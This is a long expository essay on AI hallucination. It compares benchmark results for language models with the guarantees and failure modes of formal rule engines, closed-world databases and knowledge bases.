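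For longer answers, the article reports on HalluHard, a 2026 benchmark from EPFL in Switzerland and two German institutes, the ELLIS Institute Tübingen and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and programming. A separate model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions in each conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without search and about 30% with search, the lowest rate of any configuration tested. GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate fell from 53.8% to 38.2% with search.

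The researchers check whether each cited source exists (reference grounding) and whether it supports the claim (content grounding). On the research questions, search cut Claude's reference errors from 38.6% to 7% and its content errors from 83.9% to 29.5%. The Decoder describes the drop in content errors as much smaller. It was smaller in proportion, about two thirds compared with four fifths for reference errors, but larger in percentage points.

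With search, GPT-5.2 Thinking had a reference error rate of only 6.4% but a content error rate of 51.6%. A reader who checks only that a linked paper exists will therefore miss most of the errors.

These content errors are hallucinations in the second sense, for which premise 1 has to rest on observation rather than on a theorem. HalluHard found that models often compare a claim incorrectly with the text in front of them, or don't compare the two at all. The figures are for models from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

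Hallucination rates rose in later turns of a conversation, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared. The researchers attribute this to the model receiving the whole conversation as context and building on its own mistakes. In programming, though, hallucinations became less frequent in later turns, perhaps because the requests narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function.

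Larger models generally did better, but more reasoning did not reliably help. Models that reasoned for longer also wrote longer answers with more claims, which gave them more chances to be wrong. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary chat model.

Retrieval reduces a model's need for stored knowledge but doesn't remove it, because the model still has to know what to search for. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the article that launched the benchmark, gives the example of a question about "MCP", which in context clearly means the Model Context Protocol. A model that doesn't know the term might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and then faithfully summarise irrelevant pages.

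*Hallucination-Free?*, a 2024 study by Magesh and colleagues at Stanford, tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that combined a language model with retrieval from the companies' own databases. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations. The researchers counted a response as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source that didn't support it, and the tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. GPT-4 without retrieval did worse, so the databases helped. The vendors have since changed their products, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest.

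In one of the errors, a tool presented the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current law. The test did come from a real case, the Supreme Court's 1992 decision in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, but the court had overruled *Casey* in 2022. A rule engine whose knowledge base still contained the 1992 rule would have given the same answer, with a valid derivation. The advertising could also be defended on a narrow reading, since a citation can link to a real document while the sentence beside it is false. There is a similar gap between Harmonic's slogan and the guarantee its chief executive described.

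### Easy questions, many times

Unlike AA-Omniscience and HalluHard, which use hard questions, Humanity's First Exam uses easy ones. Google released the benchmark in November 2026 and announced it in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. It has 544 elementary prompts, some with images, covering 20 basic capabilities. In one, the model is shown a neon sign and must name the colour of the third letter of each word. The benchmark is meant to measure whether a model solves such tasks, and slight variations of them, every time.

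Google's announcement mentions significant progress over the previous six months but gives no scores. The available figures come from a news report, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026). The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on every attempt for 92.4% of the question families. If one correct attempt was enough, the top twelve models all scored between 99.3% and 100%.

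The 7.6% figure overstates how often the best model gets an easy question wrong, because requiring a perfect record magnifies small error rates. If a model were right 99% of the time and its attempts were independent, it would get ten in a row right about 90% of the time. An error that someone asking once would rarely see will therefore appear often at a company that runs the same step thousands of times a day.

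These errors differ in kind from a wrong birthday because the answer is in the prompt or follows from it. A model that succeeds on one attempt evidently can find the answer, so some of the failures must come from variation between attempts, caused by sampling or small changes in wording. The spreadsheet comparison in TechRadar's article is strongest here. A calculator could answer the arithmetic questions, but a spreadsheet can't help with the neon sign until the photograph has been turned into a list of letters and colours, a task suited to a neural network.

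### How models learn to abstain

Fable and Carbon differ mostly in their willingness to answer, which developers can train. Meta described one method in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The developers had the model write factual questions about passages from its training data. The model then answered each question several times, and a grader compared the answers with the passage. Where the model was consistently informative but wrong, the developers trained it to decline. They wanted its answers to match what it had already learned, without adding new facts.

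The first AA-Omniscience scores are consistent with this result. Llama 3.1 405B had a hallucination rate of 51%, one of the lowest at the time, and Artificial Analysis noted that this put it ahead of larger versions of Kimi K2, a newer Chinese model. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, answered only 16% of the questions correctly but had a lower hallucination rate of 26%. General ability was a poor guide to hallucination rates, since some models that scored well on overall intelligence had high ones.

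In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found part of the mechanism behind hallucinations by tracing the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it answered questions about people. They found a group of features (patterns of activity that correspond to a concept) that are active by default and push the model towards saying it can't answer. When the name is familiar, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, other features suppress this default and the model answers. An invented name, Michael Batkin, doesn't trigger the suppression, so the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated the features for known names, the model answered that Batkin was a chess player.

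The mechanism can misfire on its own. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one he did not write. His name was apparently familiar enough to switch off the refusal, even though the model couldn't recall his papers. On this account, the refusal depends on whether the person is familiar, which is only a rough guide to whether the model can answer correctly.

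HalluHard includes an experiment that fits this explanation, though it used other models and had no access to their internals. The researchers asked 350 short questions about either invented entities or real but obscure ones, such as rarely cited papers or artworks in local galleries. Models tended to abstain on the invented entities and hallucinated far more often on the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that fragments of information from training are enough to prompt an answer but not enough to make it correct. This is a problem for users, who often ask about obscure subjects and seldom about ones that don't exist.

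Google has not disclosed how it trained Carbon to abstain as often as it does. According to Tom's Hardware, the company says Carbon reduces unsupported claims twice as much as Argon does. Google also says Carbon will decline to complete an action rather than fabricate a result. On AA-Omniscience, however, Carbon has a higher hallucination rate than Argon. Google's statements and this result may both be true, because supporting a response with evidence is a different task from recalling facts unaided, so a general statement that one model "hallucinates less" is not very informative.

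A more cautious model answers fewer questions. Carbon gave no fully right or wrong answer to about 37% of the questions, compared with 10% for Fable. Fable's accuracy was nine percentage points higher, and some of that gap may come from questions that Carbon could have answered correctly if it had tried. A rule engine with a small knowledge base also leaves questions unanswered, so a fair comparison has to measure how many questions each system answers at a given error rate.

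Premise 1 still holds, because every model in the table gave false answers even though the prompt told it to abstain when unsure. But the share of errors among right and wrong answers ranges from 56% for GPT-5 to 7% for Carbon, a difference far too large for the change of version to explain. Both are generative models, so learning from text does not by itself determine how high the error rate is. A stronger objection is that Carbon states its remaining errors as confidently as its correct answers, and a user can't tell from a 7% average which ones to check.

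## What a sound formal system guarantees

Premise 2 is that if a system outputs only what follows from defined relations, it states nothing that those relations do not support. To test this, we need to know what "follows from" means and whether a program can compute it. Datalog, a language for writing rules over databases, is simple enough to show both in full, and people use it for real work. Krötzsch's *Modern Datalog* cites an analysis of health records that ran 174 rules on 293 million facts.

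### One derivation in full

In Datalog, a fact is a statement that a relation holds between named things, such as "Bob is a parent of Alice". A rule is an if-then statement with variables in place of names. To apply a rule, the engine replaces the variables with names so that every condition matches a fact it already has. The conclusion, with the same names filled in, becomes a new fact. Each step is an inference, and a chain of inferences that ends in a fact is a derivation of that fact.

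The following knowledge base simplifies one of Krötzsch's examples. It has five facts:

1. Bob is a parent of Alice.
2. Cho is a parent of Alice.
3. Daniel is a parent of Cho.
4. Eiko is a parent of Cho.
5. Eiko is a parent of Finley.

It also has two rules:

- Rule A: if Y is a parent of X, then Y is an ancestor of X.
- Rule B: if Y is a parent of X and Z is an ancestor of Y, then Z is an ancestor of X.

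Forward chaining means starting from the facts and applying the rules until nothing new appears. In the first round, only rule A applies, because rule B requires an ancestor fact and the engine has none yet. Rule A matches all five facts and produces five more: Bob and Cho are ancestors of Alice, Daniel and Eiko are ancestors of Cho, and Eiko is an ancestor of Finley. In the second round, rule B applies with Alice as X and Cho as Y. Z can be Daniel or Eiko, so both are ancestors of Alice. The third round produces nothing new, so the engine stops with twelve facts.

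If a user asks whether Eiko is an ancestor of Alice, the answer is yes, and the derivation serves as an audit trail:

| Step | Statement | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eiko is a parent of Cho | Fact 4 |
| 2 | Eiko is an ancestor of Cho | Rule A, from step 1 |
| 3 | Cho is a parent of Alice | Fact 2 |
| 4 | Eiko is an ancestor of Alice | Rule B, from steps 2 and 3 |

Anyone can check these four lines without trusting the engine. The Datalog engine Nemo draws such trails as trees, though Krötzsch notes that few other Datalog engines produce them.

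Now suppose the user asks whether Daniel is an ancestor of Finley. Daniel and Eiko are both parents of Cho, and Eiko is also a parent of Finley, so many people would guess yes. But Finley's other parent could be someone else, and the engine finds no derivation. If its designers built it to abstain, it reports that it can't tell. (Many database systems would answer "no" instead, on the closed-world assumption that whatever they can't derive is false.)

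### Soundness and completeness

Ceri, Gottlob and Tanca (1989), in *What You Always Wanted to Know About Datalog*, define "follows from" without mentioning any procedure. Roughly, a fact F follows from a knowledge base S if F is true in every possible state of affairs in which all of S is true. The usual notation is S ⊨ F. Derivation is a separate notion, written S ⊢ F, which means that the engine can reach F from S by applying rules a finite number of times. Two properties connect them:

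soundness: if S ⊢ F, then S ⊨ F

completeness: if S ⊨ F, then S ⊢ F.

Datalog has both. The audit trail shows why it is sound. In any situation where the five facts and two rules are true, steps 1 and 3 are true because they are facts. Step 1 satisfies the condition of rule A, so step 2 is true. Steps 2 and 3 satisfy the conditions of rule B, so step 4 is true. The same reasoning works for a trail of any length.

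To check completeness, suppose the twelve facts are true and nothing else is. Both rules hold in this case, because the engine stopped only when they yielded nothing new. "Daniel is an ancestor of Finley" is false here, so it does not follow from the knowledge base. In another possible case, Daniel is Finley's father and all five facts are still true. The knowledge base therefore doesn't determine whether Daniel is an ancestor of Finley, and abstaining is the correct response.

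Completeness is easy to confuse with coverage. This engine is complete because it can derive everything that follows from its five facts about one family, but it can't answer questions about any other family.

Premise 2 requires only soundness. Ceri and colleagues illustrate the lack of completeness with Prolog, an older and richer rule language than Datalog. They write rules defining cousins of the same generation, starting with the one that refers to itself, and ask for Ann's cousins. Prolog tries the rules in order, so it runs forever without returning any answer, true or false. Rule order doesn't matter in Datalog, and its basic procedure always stops.

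Soundness guarantees true conclusions only if the premises are true. Suppose someone entered fact 4 incorrectly, and Cho's mother is actually called Emiko. The engine still derives that Eiko is an ancestor of Alice, and every step is still valid. But soundness helps to find the mistake. If the conclusion is false, at least one of the two facts and two rules used to derive it must be false, so a user has only four statements to check, whereas a wrong date from a language model comes with no such list.

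In logic, "sound" can also describe an argument that is valid and has true premises, so its conclusion is true. A sound system guarantees only that its arguments are valid. A buyer who reads about "sound reasoning" in a brochure could easily think the system's conclusions are guaranteed to be true.

*Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that shows how much the two meanings can differ. To determine whether a simple statement is true, the system's reasoner prompts a language model first to verify the statement and then to refute it. The model could neither verify nor refute "America was discovered in 1492", because other people had reached America earlier but the date is right from a European perspective.

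Allen and colleagues prove that the reasoner is still sound and complete. The proof works because soundness covers every possible assignment of truth values to simple statements, and the model's answers are one such assignment. It would also hold for a model that got every statement wrong. They separately test how good the model's judgements are, using questions from SimpleQA and from GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

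Soundness is also a property of a method, and a program may implement the method incorrectly. Practical Datalog engines are complex and heavily optimised, and Krötzsch knows of no attempt to verify one in full. He mentions a proposal to check individual results instead, with a separate checker written in the proof assistant Lean.

### Repeatable answers and explained answers

A system is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output. In Datalog, even changing the order of the rules makes no difference to the result. But a deterministic system repeats its errors as reliably as its correct answers. The reasoner that Allen and colleagues designed uses a language model that may judge the same statement differently on different occasions, so the reasoner stores the first verdict permanently. If that verdict is wrong, the reasoner will keep repeating the error. A language model that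 always picks the most probable next token is also close to deterministic, and it could give the same wrong birthday on every attempt.

A deterministic answer can still be arbitrary. Krötzsch considers two rules. The first makes a human underage if they are not an adult, and the second makes a human an adult if they are not underage. Given only that Alice is human, an engine that applies rules one at a time will conclude that she is underage if it starts with the first rule, and an adult if it starts with the second. The same file may give the same answer every time, but that answer depends on which rule the engine applies first, not on any fact about Alice. The usual remedy is to arrange rules in layers, so that a rule can use "not" only for relations the engine has finished computing in a lower layer. These two rules can't be arranged that way, so a layered system rejects them.

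Explainability is another separate property. An audit trail shows how the system reached its answer, and it is just as clear when the system names the wrong grandmother. Cook told Nihill that a customer could receive a record that anyone can check independently, "showing why those decisions were the right decisions to make". Such a record can show that a decision followed the rules, which is useful in a dispute over whether a bank followed its own policy, but it can't show that the policy was right.

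Krötzsch is also cautious about how much a proof explains. People want explanations for different purposes, such as assigning blame or checking legal compliance, and he expects most of these to need extra tools on top of the proof. He adds that there seems to be no conclusive evidence for the old claim that formal logic is inherently easier to understand than step-by-step programs.

### What one contradiction can do

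A knowledge base is consistent if it never implies both a statement and its negation. True statements can't contradict one another, so a knowledge base that contains only truths is consistent. But a consistent knowledge base can still contain falsehoods, as the version with the wrong grandmother does. A consistency check finds an error only if the error contradicts something else in the knowledge base.

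The family example can't be inconsistent at all, because it has no way to express a negative statement. If someone adds "Alice is a parent of Eiko", the engine derives that Alice is her own ancestor and carries on. An engineer who wanted to catch such errors could move to a logic with negation and add the rule that nobody is their own ancestor. But in classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics, the resulting contradiction makes it possible to prove anything:

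1. Alice is an ancestor of Alice. (This follows from the facts and rules A and B.)
2. Alice is not an ancestor of Alice. (This follows from the new rule.)
3. Alice is an ancestor of Alice, or Adam Kalai was born on 3 July. (This follows from line 1, since "P or Q" is true whenever P is.)
4. Adam Kalai was born on 3 July. (This follows from lines 2 and 3, since line 2 rules out the first alternative.)

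The proof's conclusion is one of the wrong dates that DeepSeek-V3 gave. The same steps would prove any other date. Logicians call this explosion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996, revised 2026), William of Soissons discovered the argument in the twelfth century.

Explosion doesn't violate soundness. No state of affairs makes lines 1 and 2 both true, so none makes the knowledge base true and the conclusion false. Premise 2 still holds, but it no longer excludes any statement, because the relations now support all of them.

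A theorem prover can accidentally prove a claim from unrelated information. Many provers test a claim by adding its negation to the knowledge base and searching for a contradiction. If the knowledge base already contains a contradiction, the prover may find it and report that it has proved the claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that data-entry mistakes and conflicting sources commonly make stored information inconsistent, and that no general algorithm can find every contradiction.

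Some contradictions come from a single rule. Cook gave Nihill the example of the barber of Seville, who shaves all the men in town who don't shave themselves, as a question that automated reasoning can't answer. As Nihill words the puzzle, the answer is that the barber shaves himself. The paradox arises only if he shaves those men and nobody else, because then he shaves himself if and only if he doesn't. A classical reasoner can still prove that no such barber exists. It reaches a contradiction only if someone has entered his existence as a fact.

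A logic is paraconsistent if explosion is not valid in it. One of the simplest, LP, has three truth values: true only, false only, and both. An inference is valid in LP if its conclusion is at least true (true only or both) whenever its premises are. Suppose "Alice is an ancestor of Alice" has the value both, and "Kalai was born on 3 July" has the value false only. Lines 1 and 2 are then at least true, and so is line 3, because one of its alternatives is. Line 4 is false only, so the step to it is invalid.

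But the same assignment also makes it invalid in LP to infer Q from P and "if P then Q", which is what a rule engine does whenever it applies a rule. LP treats "if P then Q" as "not P, or Q". If P is both true and false and Q is false only, both premises are at least true, but Q isn't. Logicians can repair this by adding a different kind of "if". Another approach, adaptive logic, allows the ordinary steps by default and withdraws a conclusion if it turns out to depend on something contradictory.

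Allen and colleagues chose a paraconsistent logic for their reasoner because language models are inconsistent. A model asked separately whether it can verify a statement and whether it can refute it might answer yes to both. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* explains that such a logic lets us call a theory inconsistent without calling it absurd. The contradiction becomes a fault to repair or study. In a database, an error about Alice's family would no longer "prove" anything about Kalai's birthday, but someone would still have to work out which statement about Alice was false.

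### The database, the calculator and "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable. Their example is a program with a database and a calculator that outputs "I don't know" whenever it can't look up or calculate the answer. They define a language model as any probability distribution over responses, so this program counts as one even though it was not trained on text.

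"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses a program made of explicit facts and arithmetic rules to show that a language model need not hallucinate, which concedes a good deal to the formal side. The paper also accepts that a model that never errs cannot be calibrated in the sense of its theorem. Suppose that when someone asks for a birthday, real text gives a date 90% of the time and "I don't know" 10% of the time, while the program always answers "I don't know". The difference between the program's 100% and real text's 10% makes δ, the measure of miscalibration, 0.9. The theorem's lower bound on errors then falls just below zero, so it no longer implies that the program must make any. The program avoids false statements by not imitating real text, which is what pretraining teaches a model to do.

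However, abstention keeps the error rate at zero, while the formal parts supply the correct answers. If the program could not say "I don't know", it would have to guess at most questions and would often be wrong, however good its database. A program with no database or calculator would still make no errors, because it would always abstain. In OpenAI's summary of the work, Kalai and colleagues point out that some questions are unanswerable for any model, whatever its size or reasoning ability. Every design therefore needs a way to abstain, including a rule engine asked about Daniel and Finley.

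The formal parts also provide an exact test of when to abstain, because the system can check whether a question is in the database or a sum is well formed. A language model has to estimate whether it knows the answer, and a familiar name can mislead it, as happened with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Crediting the whole result to abstention makes it easy to overlook this advantage of explicit knowledge.

The example also assumes premises 3 and 4. If the database listed the symbol for gold as Ag, the symbol for silver, the program would give the wrong answer every time someone asked. The program never has to interpret unfamiliar wording because it accepts only a fixed list of questions and well-formed sums. A user who rephrases a question may therefore get "I don't know" even though the answer is in the database.

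### The form in which premise 2 holds

If a system asserts only what it derives from its knowledge base, its inference method is sound, and its software carries out that method correctly, then everything it asserts is true whenever the knowledge base is true. If the logic is explosive, the knowledge base must also be consistent for this guarantee to exclude anything. An engine that answers "no" whenever it finds no derivation also assumes that the knowledge base leaves out nothing relevant. Under these conditions, premise 2 guarantees that the system produces no outputs unsupported by its knowledge base.

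## When the stored facts or rules are wrong or missing

Premise 3 is that the system's facts and rules are true and sufficient. If they aren't, a sound engine can output a falsehood even when it works correctly. This can happen in at least four ways, all of which a small airline database can illustrate.

### Four false answers from one database

Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, used an airline to introduce the closed-world assumption. The database below adapts his example. It has three facts:

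1. Flight 203 goes from Toronto to Vancouver.
2. Flight 310 goes from Boston to Los Angeles.
3. Flight 415 goes from Boston to Lisbon.

It also has two rules: every flight from Boston to Los Angeles serves meals, and if some flight goes from X to Y, there is a direct flight from X to Y.

| Fault | What is actually the case | What the system answers |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | Flight 203 goes to Victoria, and a clerk typed the wrong city | There is a direct flight from Toronto to Vancouver |
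| Outdated fact | The airline dropped flight 415 last month | There is a direct flight from Boston to Lisbon |
| Rule with a missing exception | Flight 310 leaves at midnight and serves no meals | Flight 310 serves meals |
| Missing fact read as a negative | The airline has just opened a Vancouver–Toulouse route that nobody has entered | There is no direct flight from Vancouver to Toulouse |

The first two faults are easy to find in real knowledge bases. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) audited 557 questions based on little-known entries in Wikidata, a general knowledge base edited by volunteers. Wikidata listed 2015 as the founding year of Makran Medical College, while Wikipedia listed 2017. Wikidata also still listed Los Gatos as the headquarters of the streaming company Roku, which moved to San Jose in 2019.

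One remedy for the third fault is to make the rule a default, so that flights from Boston to Los Angeles serve meals unless the database lists them as exceptions. Reiter's *On Reasoning by Default* discusses exceptions of this kind. But if nobody has listed flight 310, the engine treats it as an ordinary flight and gives the same wrong answer, now because the database is missing a fact.

The engine gives the fourth answer even though no fact or rule in the database is false. It looks for a flight from Vancouver to Toulouse, but Facts 1, 2 and 3 don't match and no rule produces new flights. Every attempt at a proof therefore fails, and the engine answers "no". Clark's *Negation as Failure* (1978) describes this procedure, which infers not-P if every possible proof of P fails. Reiter's assumption is slightly broader because it makes P false whenever no proof exists, even if a search for one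 would never finish.

Under Reiter's definition, the system answers from an enlarged database. For every simple statement F that it can't prove from the original database DB (DB ⊬ F), it adds "not F". One of these additions is "No flight goes from Vancouver to Toulouse", so the answer follows logically from the enlarged database, but it rests on a false premise that the system added itself. Clark showed that negation as failure reaches only conclusions that follow from a "completed" database, which adds to the list of flights the claim that there are no others.

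The added statements can contradict the original ones. Suppose a database records only that flight 500 goes to either Boston or Lisbon. The system can't prove either destination, so it adds that the flight does not go to Boston and does not go to Lisbon. Reiter proved that such contradictions can't arise in a consistent database if every statement in it has at most one positive conclusion, as all facts and rules in basic Datalog do.

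### What it costs to answer "unknown"

Under the open-world assumption, a missing row means only that the system lacks the information. The engine would correctly answer "unknown" to the question about Toulouse. But it would also answer "unknown" about every route the airline doesn't fly, which wouldn't help a passenger who needs to know whether to book a connection.

Reiter gives an example with four teachers, two of whom teach student B. Most people asked who does not teach B would name the other two. An open-world system returns no names, because the database doesn't contain the fact that those two don't teach B. Someone could enter the negative facts, but they usually far outnumber the positive ones. An airline that serves 200 airports has 39,800 possible routes, counting each direction separately. If it flies 1,000 of them, someone has to enter 38,800 negative facts and keep them current.

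Reiter thought the closed-world assumption was warranted in most applications, but he was writing about databases like the airline's. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) points out that most web-scale knowledge bases use the open-world assumption because nobody could list everything they might contain. If such a system answers "no" when asked whether Harvard has a physics department, the only reason may be a gap in the data.

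As a compromise, an engineer can close only part of the database by adding a completeness assertion, such as "all departures from Vancouver are listed". The system then answers "no" for missing routes from Vancouver and "unknown" for missing routes from Boston. This is probably the best of the three options, but the assertion is itself a stored fact that becomes false on the day the Toulouse route opens.

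Some systems automatically make the "partial completeness assumption" that if an entry lists at least one value for a relation, it lists all of them. This works well for birthplaces. But Razniewski and colleagues' sample entry for Marie Curie lists only Polish citizenship, although she also held Russian and French citizenship. A system using the assumption would conclude that she was never a French citizen.

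### Whether these answers are hallucinations

All four answers in the table are plausible, false and presented as fact, so they are hallucinations in the first sense. A passenger who misses out on the Toulouse flight because of a wrong answer has the same problem whether a language model or a rule engine produced it.

In the second sense, which concerns support from a source, the first three answers are not hallucinations, because the database supports them. The error is in the database itself. Whether the fourth is a hallucination depends on whether the database is meant to be a complete timetable. If it is, a missing row is evidence that there is no flight, so the answer has support. If it is just a collection of known flights, the answer goes beyond its source. That makes it a hallucination in the older summarisation usage, but not under the definition that Liu and colleagues propose,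 which exempts claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts.

Auditors sometimes make a similar distinction. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) examined 606 instances in which an automatic verifier had rejected a claim in a model's answer. It separately counted true hallucinations, verifier errors, claims that fell outside the collected guidelines, and mismatches between versions of a guideline. Separate counts help engineers because an outdated guideline and an invented dose need different fixes. But a vendor could also use these categories to report zero hallucinations for a system that gives patients outdated advice.

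### How errors accumulate

A conclusion often depends on many stored facts. If each is right with probability 0.98, independently of the others, the probability that ten of them are all right is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82.

If 2% of the entries in a knowledge base are wrong, a conclusion that depends on ten of them would have at least one false premise about 18% of the time. With 5% wrong, that rises to about 40%. For all ten premises to be right 95% of the time, each would have to be right about 99.5% of the time.

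The conclusion can be true by luck even if a premise is false, so it has at least an 82% chance of being true. Treating the errors as independent is also a simplification, since errors tend to cluster in badly maintained entries. But however the errors are related, ten premises that each have a 2% chance of being wrong have at most a 20% chance of including an error, so the probability that all are right is at least 80%. If the errors always occurred together, it would be 98%.

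*FactNet* (2026) measured the effect in a very large multilingual knowledge base. Annotators checked 3,000 relations by hand and found that 95.3% of those the software had built by directly joining records were correct, compared with 91.8% of those that took one further step to derive and 88.2% of those that took two. Each further step multiplied accuracy by about 0.96. If that continued for ten steps, which nobody has tested, about 65% would be correct.

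A wrong rule can do more damage than a wrong fact because it affects every case it applies to, whereas a mistyped destination affects answers about one flight.

### How accurate large knowledge bases are

Nobody can check tens of millions of statements by hand, so auditors judge a random sample and use the share that is correct to estimate the accuracy of the whole. *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (2026) explains that this estimate must be unbiased and should come with a confidence interval that shows how far off it could be.

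The choice of sample can make a knowledge base look better than it is. *Validating DBpedia Triple Sets for Natural Language Generation* (2026) studied DBpedia, which stores facts from Wikipedia as triples (subject, relation, object), using two lists of popular entities and a separate random list. The popular entities come from better Wikipedia articles, and people are more likely to have checked them, so an audit limited to them would be weak evidence about the rest.

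YAGO, another knowledge base drawn from Wikipedia, has one of the better-documented accuracy figures. According to *Machine Knowledge* (2020), its designers preferred precision even if it meant leaving facts out, and evaluated samples by hand. *Evaluating the Knowledge Base Completion Potential of GPT* (2023) puts YAGO's validated accuracy above 95%. It also reports that Google never put its Knowledge Vault project into production, partly because the project's accuracy fell short of 99%. By the calculation above, even 99% accuracy leaves about a 10% chance of an error among ten premises.

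*Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs* (2024) cites a finding that 0.24% of Wikidata's statements, over a million, need checking. Wikidata lists several values for each of these statements, but the statements lack a required qualifier, such as a date. This percentage is not an error rate, because many of the statements may be true, and the check would miss a wrong founding year that has all its qualifiers.

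Missing facts are harder to count than wrong ones, because an auditor can't sample what isn't there. Razniewski and colleagues describe a method that uses the Good–Turing estimator, the same tool that turns the singleton rate into a lower bound on a base model's errors. Suppose Wikidata has D entities of some kind, n of them come up in edits during a certain period, and f₁ of those come up only once. The estimated true number is

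D/(1 − f₁/n).

If a knowledge base stores 600 entities and a quarter of the edited ones have been seen only once, the estimated total is 800, so about 200 are missing. Researchers tested estimators of this type on eight classes, and the estimates converged on the true number for five. Rare facts cause trouble for both designs because a language model tends to guess at them and a knowledge base tends to leave them out.

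### Knowledge bases written by language models

A language model can fill these gaps cheaply, but its errors then become stored facts. *GPTKB v1.5* (2025) describes a knowledge base built entirely from GPT-4.1's answers. The researchers asked the model for facts about the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then about the entities named in its answers, and so on through ten layers. They obtained 100 million triples about 6.1 million entities for $14,136 in usage fees.

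In a manual check of 100 triples, 75% were correct and 14% incorrect. An automatic check of 1,000 found 75.5% correct and 19.5% incorrect. The rest were undecidable, mostly because part of the triple made no sense. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024) gives an example of an incorrect triple from an earlier version. Most of the facts in the entry for the cartoonist Jorge Cham are correct, including his university and his comic strip, but the spouse it lists is invented. A rule engine using this entry would return the invented spouse every time it was asked who he married, and could also infer false in-law relationships.

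The latest version is much better. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million entities. People compared 200 triples with evidence from the web and judged 94.5% true and 2.0% false, with the rest plausible or implausible but unconfirmed. Since 2.0% of 200 is four triples, the actual share of false triples could be from about 0.8% to 5%. At 2.0%, the knowledge base would contain about 770,000 false statements.

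Some of the improvement may come from identifying things correctly rather than from a model that knows more. The name "Munich" can mean a city or a 2005 film, and a statement that is true of one may be false of the other. GPTKB 2.0 gives each its own identifier and description. When an automatic judge saw the triples without the descriptions, the share it rated true fell from 92.8% to 80.0%, not far above the figure for version 1.5. The system still sometimes wrongly decides that two different names mean the same thing, as it did in 9 of 100 sampled merges.

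An accuracy of 94.5% is close to YAGO's, but storing a model's knowledge in a database doesn't make it more reliable. Comparing this figure with the error rates in AA-Omniscience would be unfair, because the examiners chose hard questions for that test, whereas here the model mostly chose which facts to state. GPTKB 2.0 lets users trace every triple back through the model's answers to the starting entity, but this leads them only to text the model generated, not to a document that supports the triple.

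The project also shows how much Wikidata leaves out. An estimated 36.8% of GPTKB's entities have no Wikidata entry. Checkers could verify 96% of a sample of all GPTKB entities, so even if every unverified entity were among those missing from Wikidata, about half a million real entities would still be missing. Not all of them necessarily belong in Wikidata, but it can't answer questions about them.

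### A language model as the source of truth values

Allen and colleagues' reasoner gets each truth value from the model when it needs one, instead of using answers stored in advance. Its conclusions are therefore only as reliable as the model's answers.

On statements made from SimpleQA questions, three large models (Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) had an average F1 score of 0.74. F1 measures accuracy, where 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.5 here. The score covers only the 58% of statements that received a definite verdict. On about 31%, the models contradicted themselves by both verifying and refuting the same statement. When asked only whether each statement was true or false, the models always answered, but their score fell to 0.66. Newer models would presumably do better, but a reasoner that relied on these verdicts would reason validly from premises that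 are often false.

The paraconsistent logic is more useful for finding errors that people have put into a knowledge base. Allen and colleagues tested this in a 2026 extended version of their paper, using 28 rules and 200 facts about medicines. Some rules were deliberately false, such as the rule that benzodiazepines are not addictive. The engine applied the rules and derived 712 new statements, including that Valium, a benzodiazepine, is not addictive. GPT-4o then tried to both verify and refute each statement.

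The check found 92 conflicts between what the rules implied and what the model judged true. For example, the rules implied that 25 opioids were non-addictive and that 11 beta-blockers were safe for people with asthma. An ordinary consistency check could have missed these rules. Because the logic is paraconsistent, each contradiction affected only the drug concerned.

The test was artificial, as Allen and colleagues acknowledge, and opioids are well known to be addictive. Given the scores on SimpleQA, the same judge would probably miss more errors about obscure drugs, and it might also object to correct rules. Still, the language model checks the formal rules here, whereas formal layers are usually promoted as a way to catch the language model's mistakes.

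### Whether errors get corrected

Defenders of formal systems can reply that people can locate an error in a knowledge base, correct it once and audit the result. People can locate the error, as the example of the wrong grandmother showed, but only once somebody knows that a conclusion is wrong. Being able to correct it once is a real advantage over a trained model. Deleting the rule about benzodiazepines removes all 11 false conclusions about them, whereas a language model has no single entry to delete. A language model with retrieval shares some of this advantage, since its operators can replace an outdated document. People can also audit a knowledge base by sampling it, although a sample only lets them estimate how many errors there are and doesn't show where to find them all.

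The difficulty is noticing the error. Razniewski and colleagues no longer print examples of incomplete entries because readers kept filling them in. Correcting an entry seems to take little effort once someone has pointed it out. But Roku's old address was still in Wikidata years after the company moved, even though anyone could have changed it. Automatic tools offer limited help. According to *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs*, earlier machine-learning methods mostly found faults in how the data was organised rather than false facts.

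*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) reports on another formal collection, FormalConjectures, which contained 3,604 mathematical statements by 2 October 2026. By then, its maintainers had accepted 511 corrections to statements that did not match their intended meaning, or about one correction for every seven statements. Errors were therefore common, but people did find and fix them.

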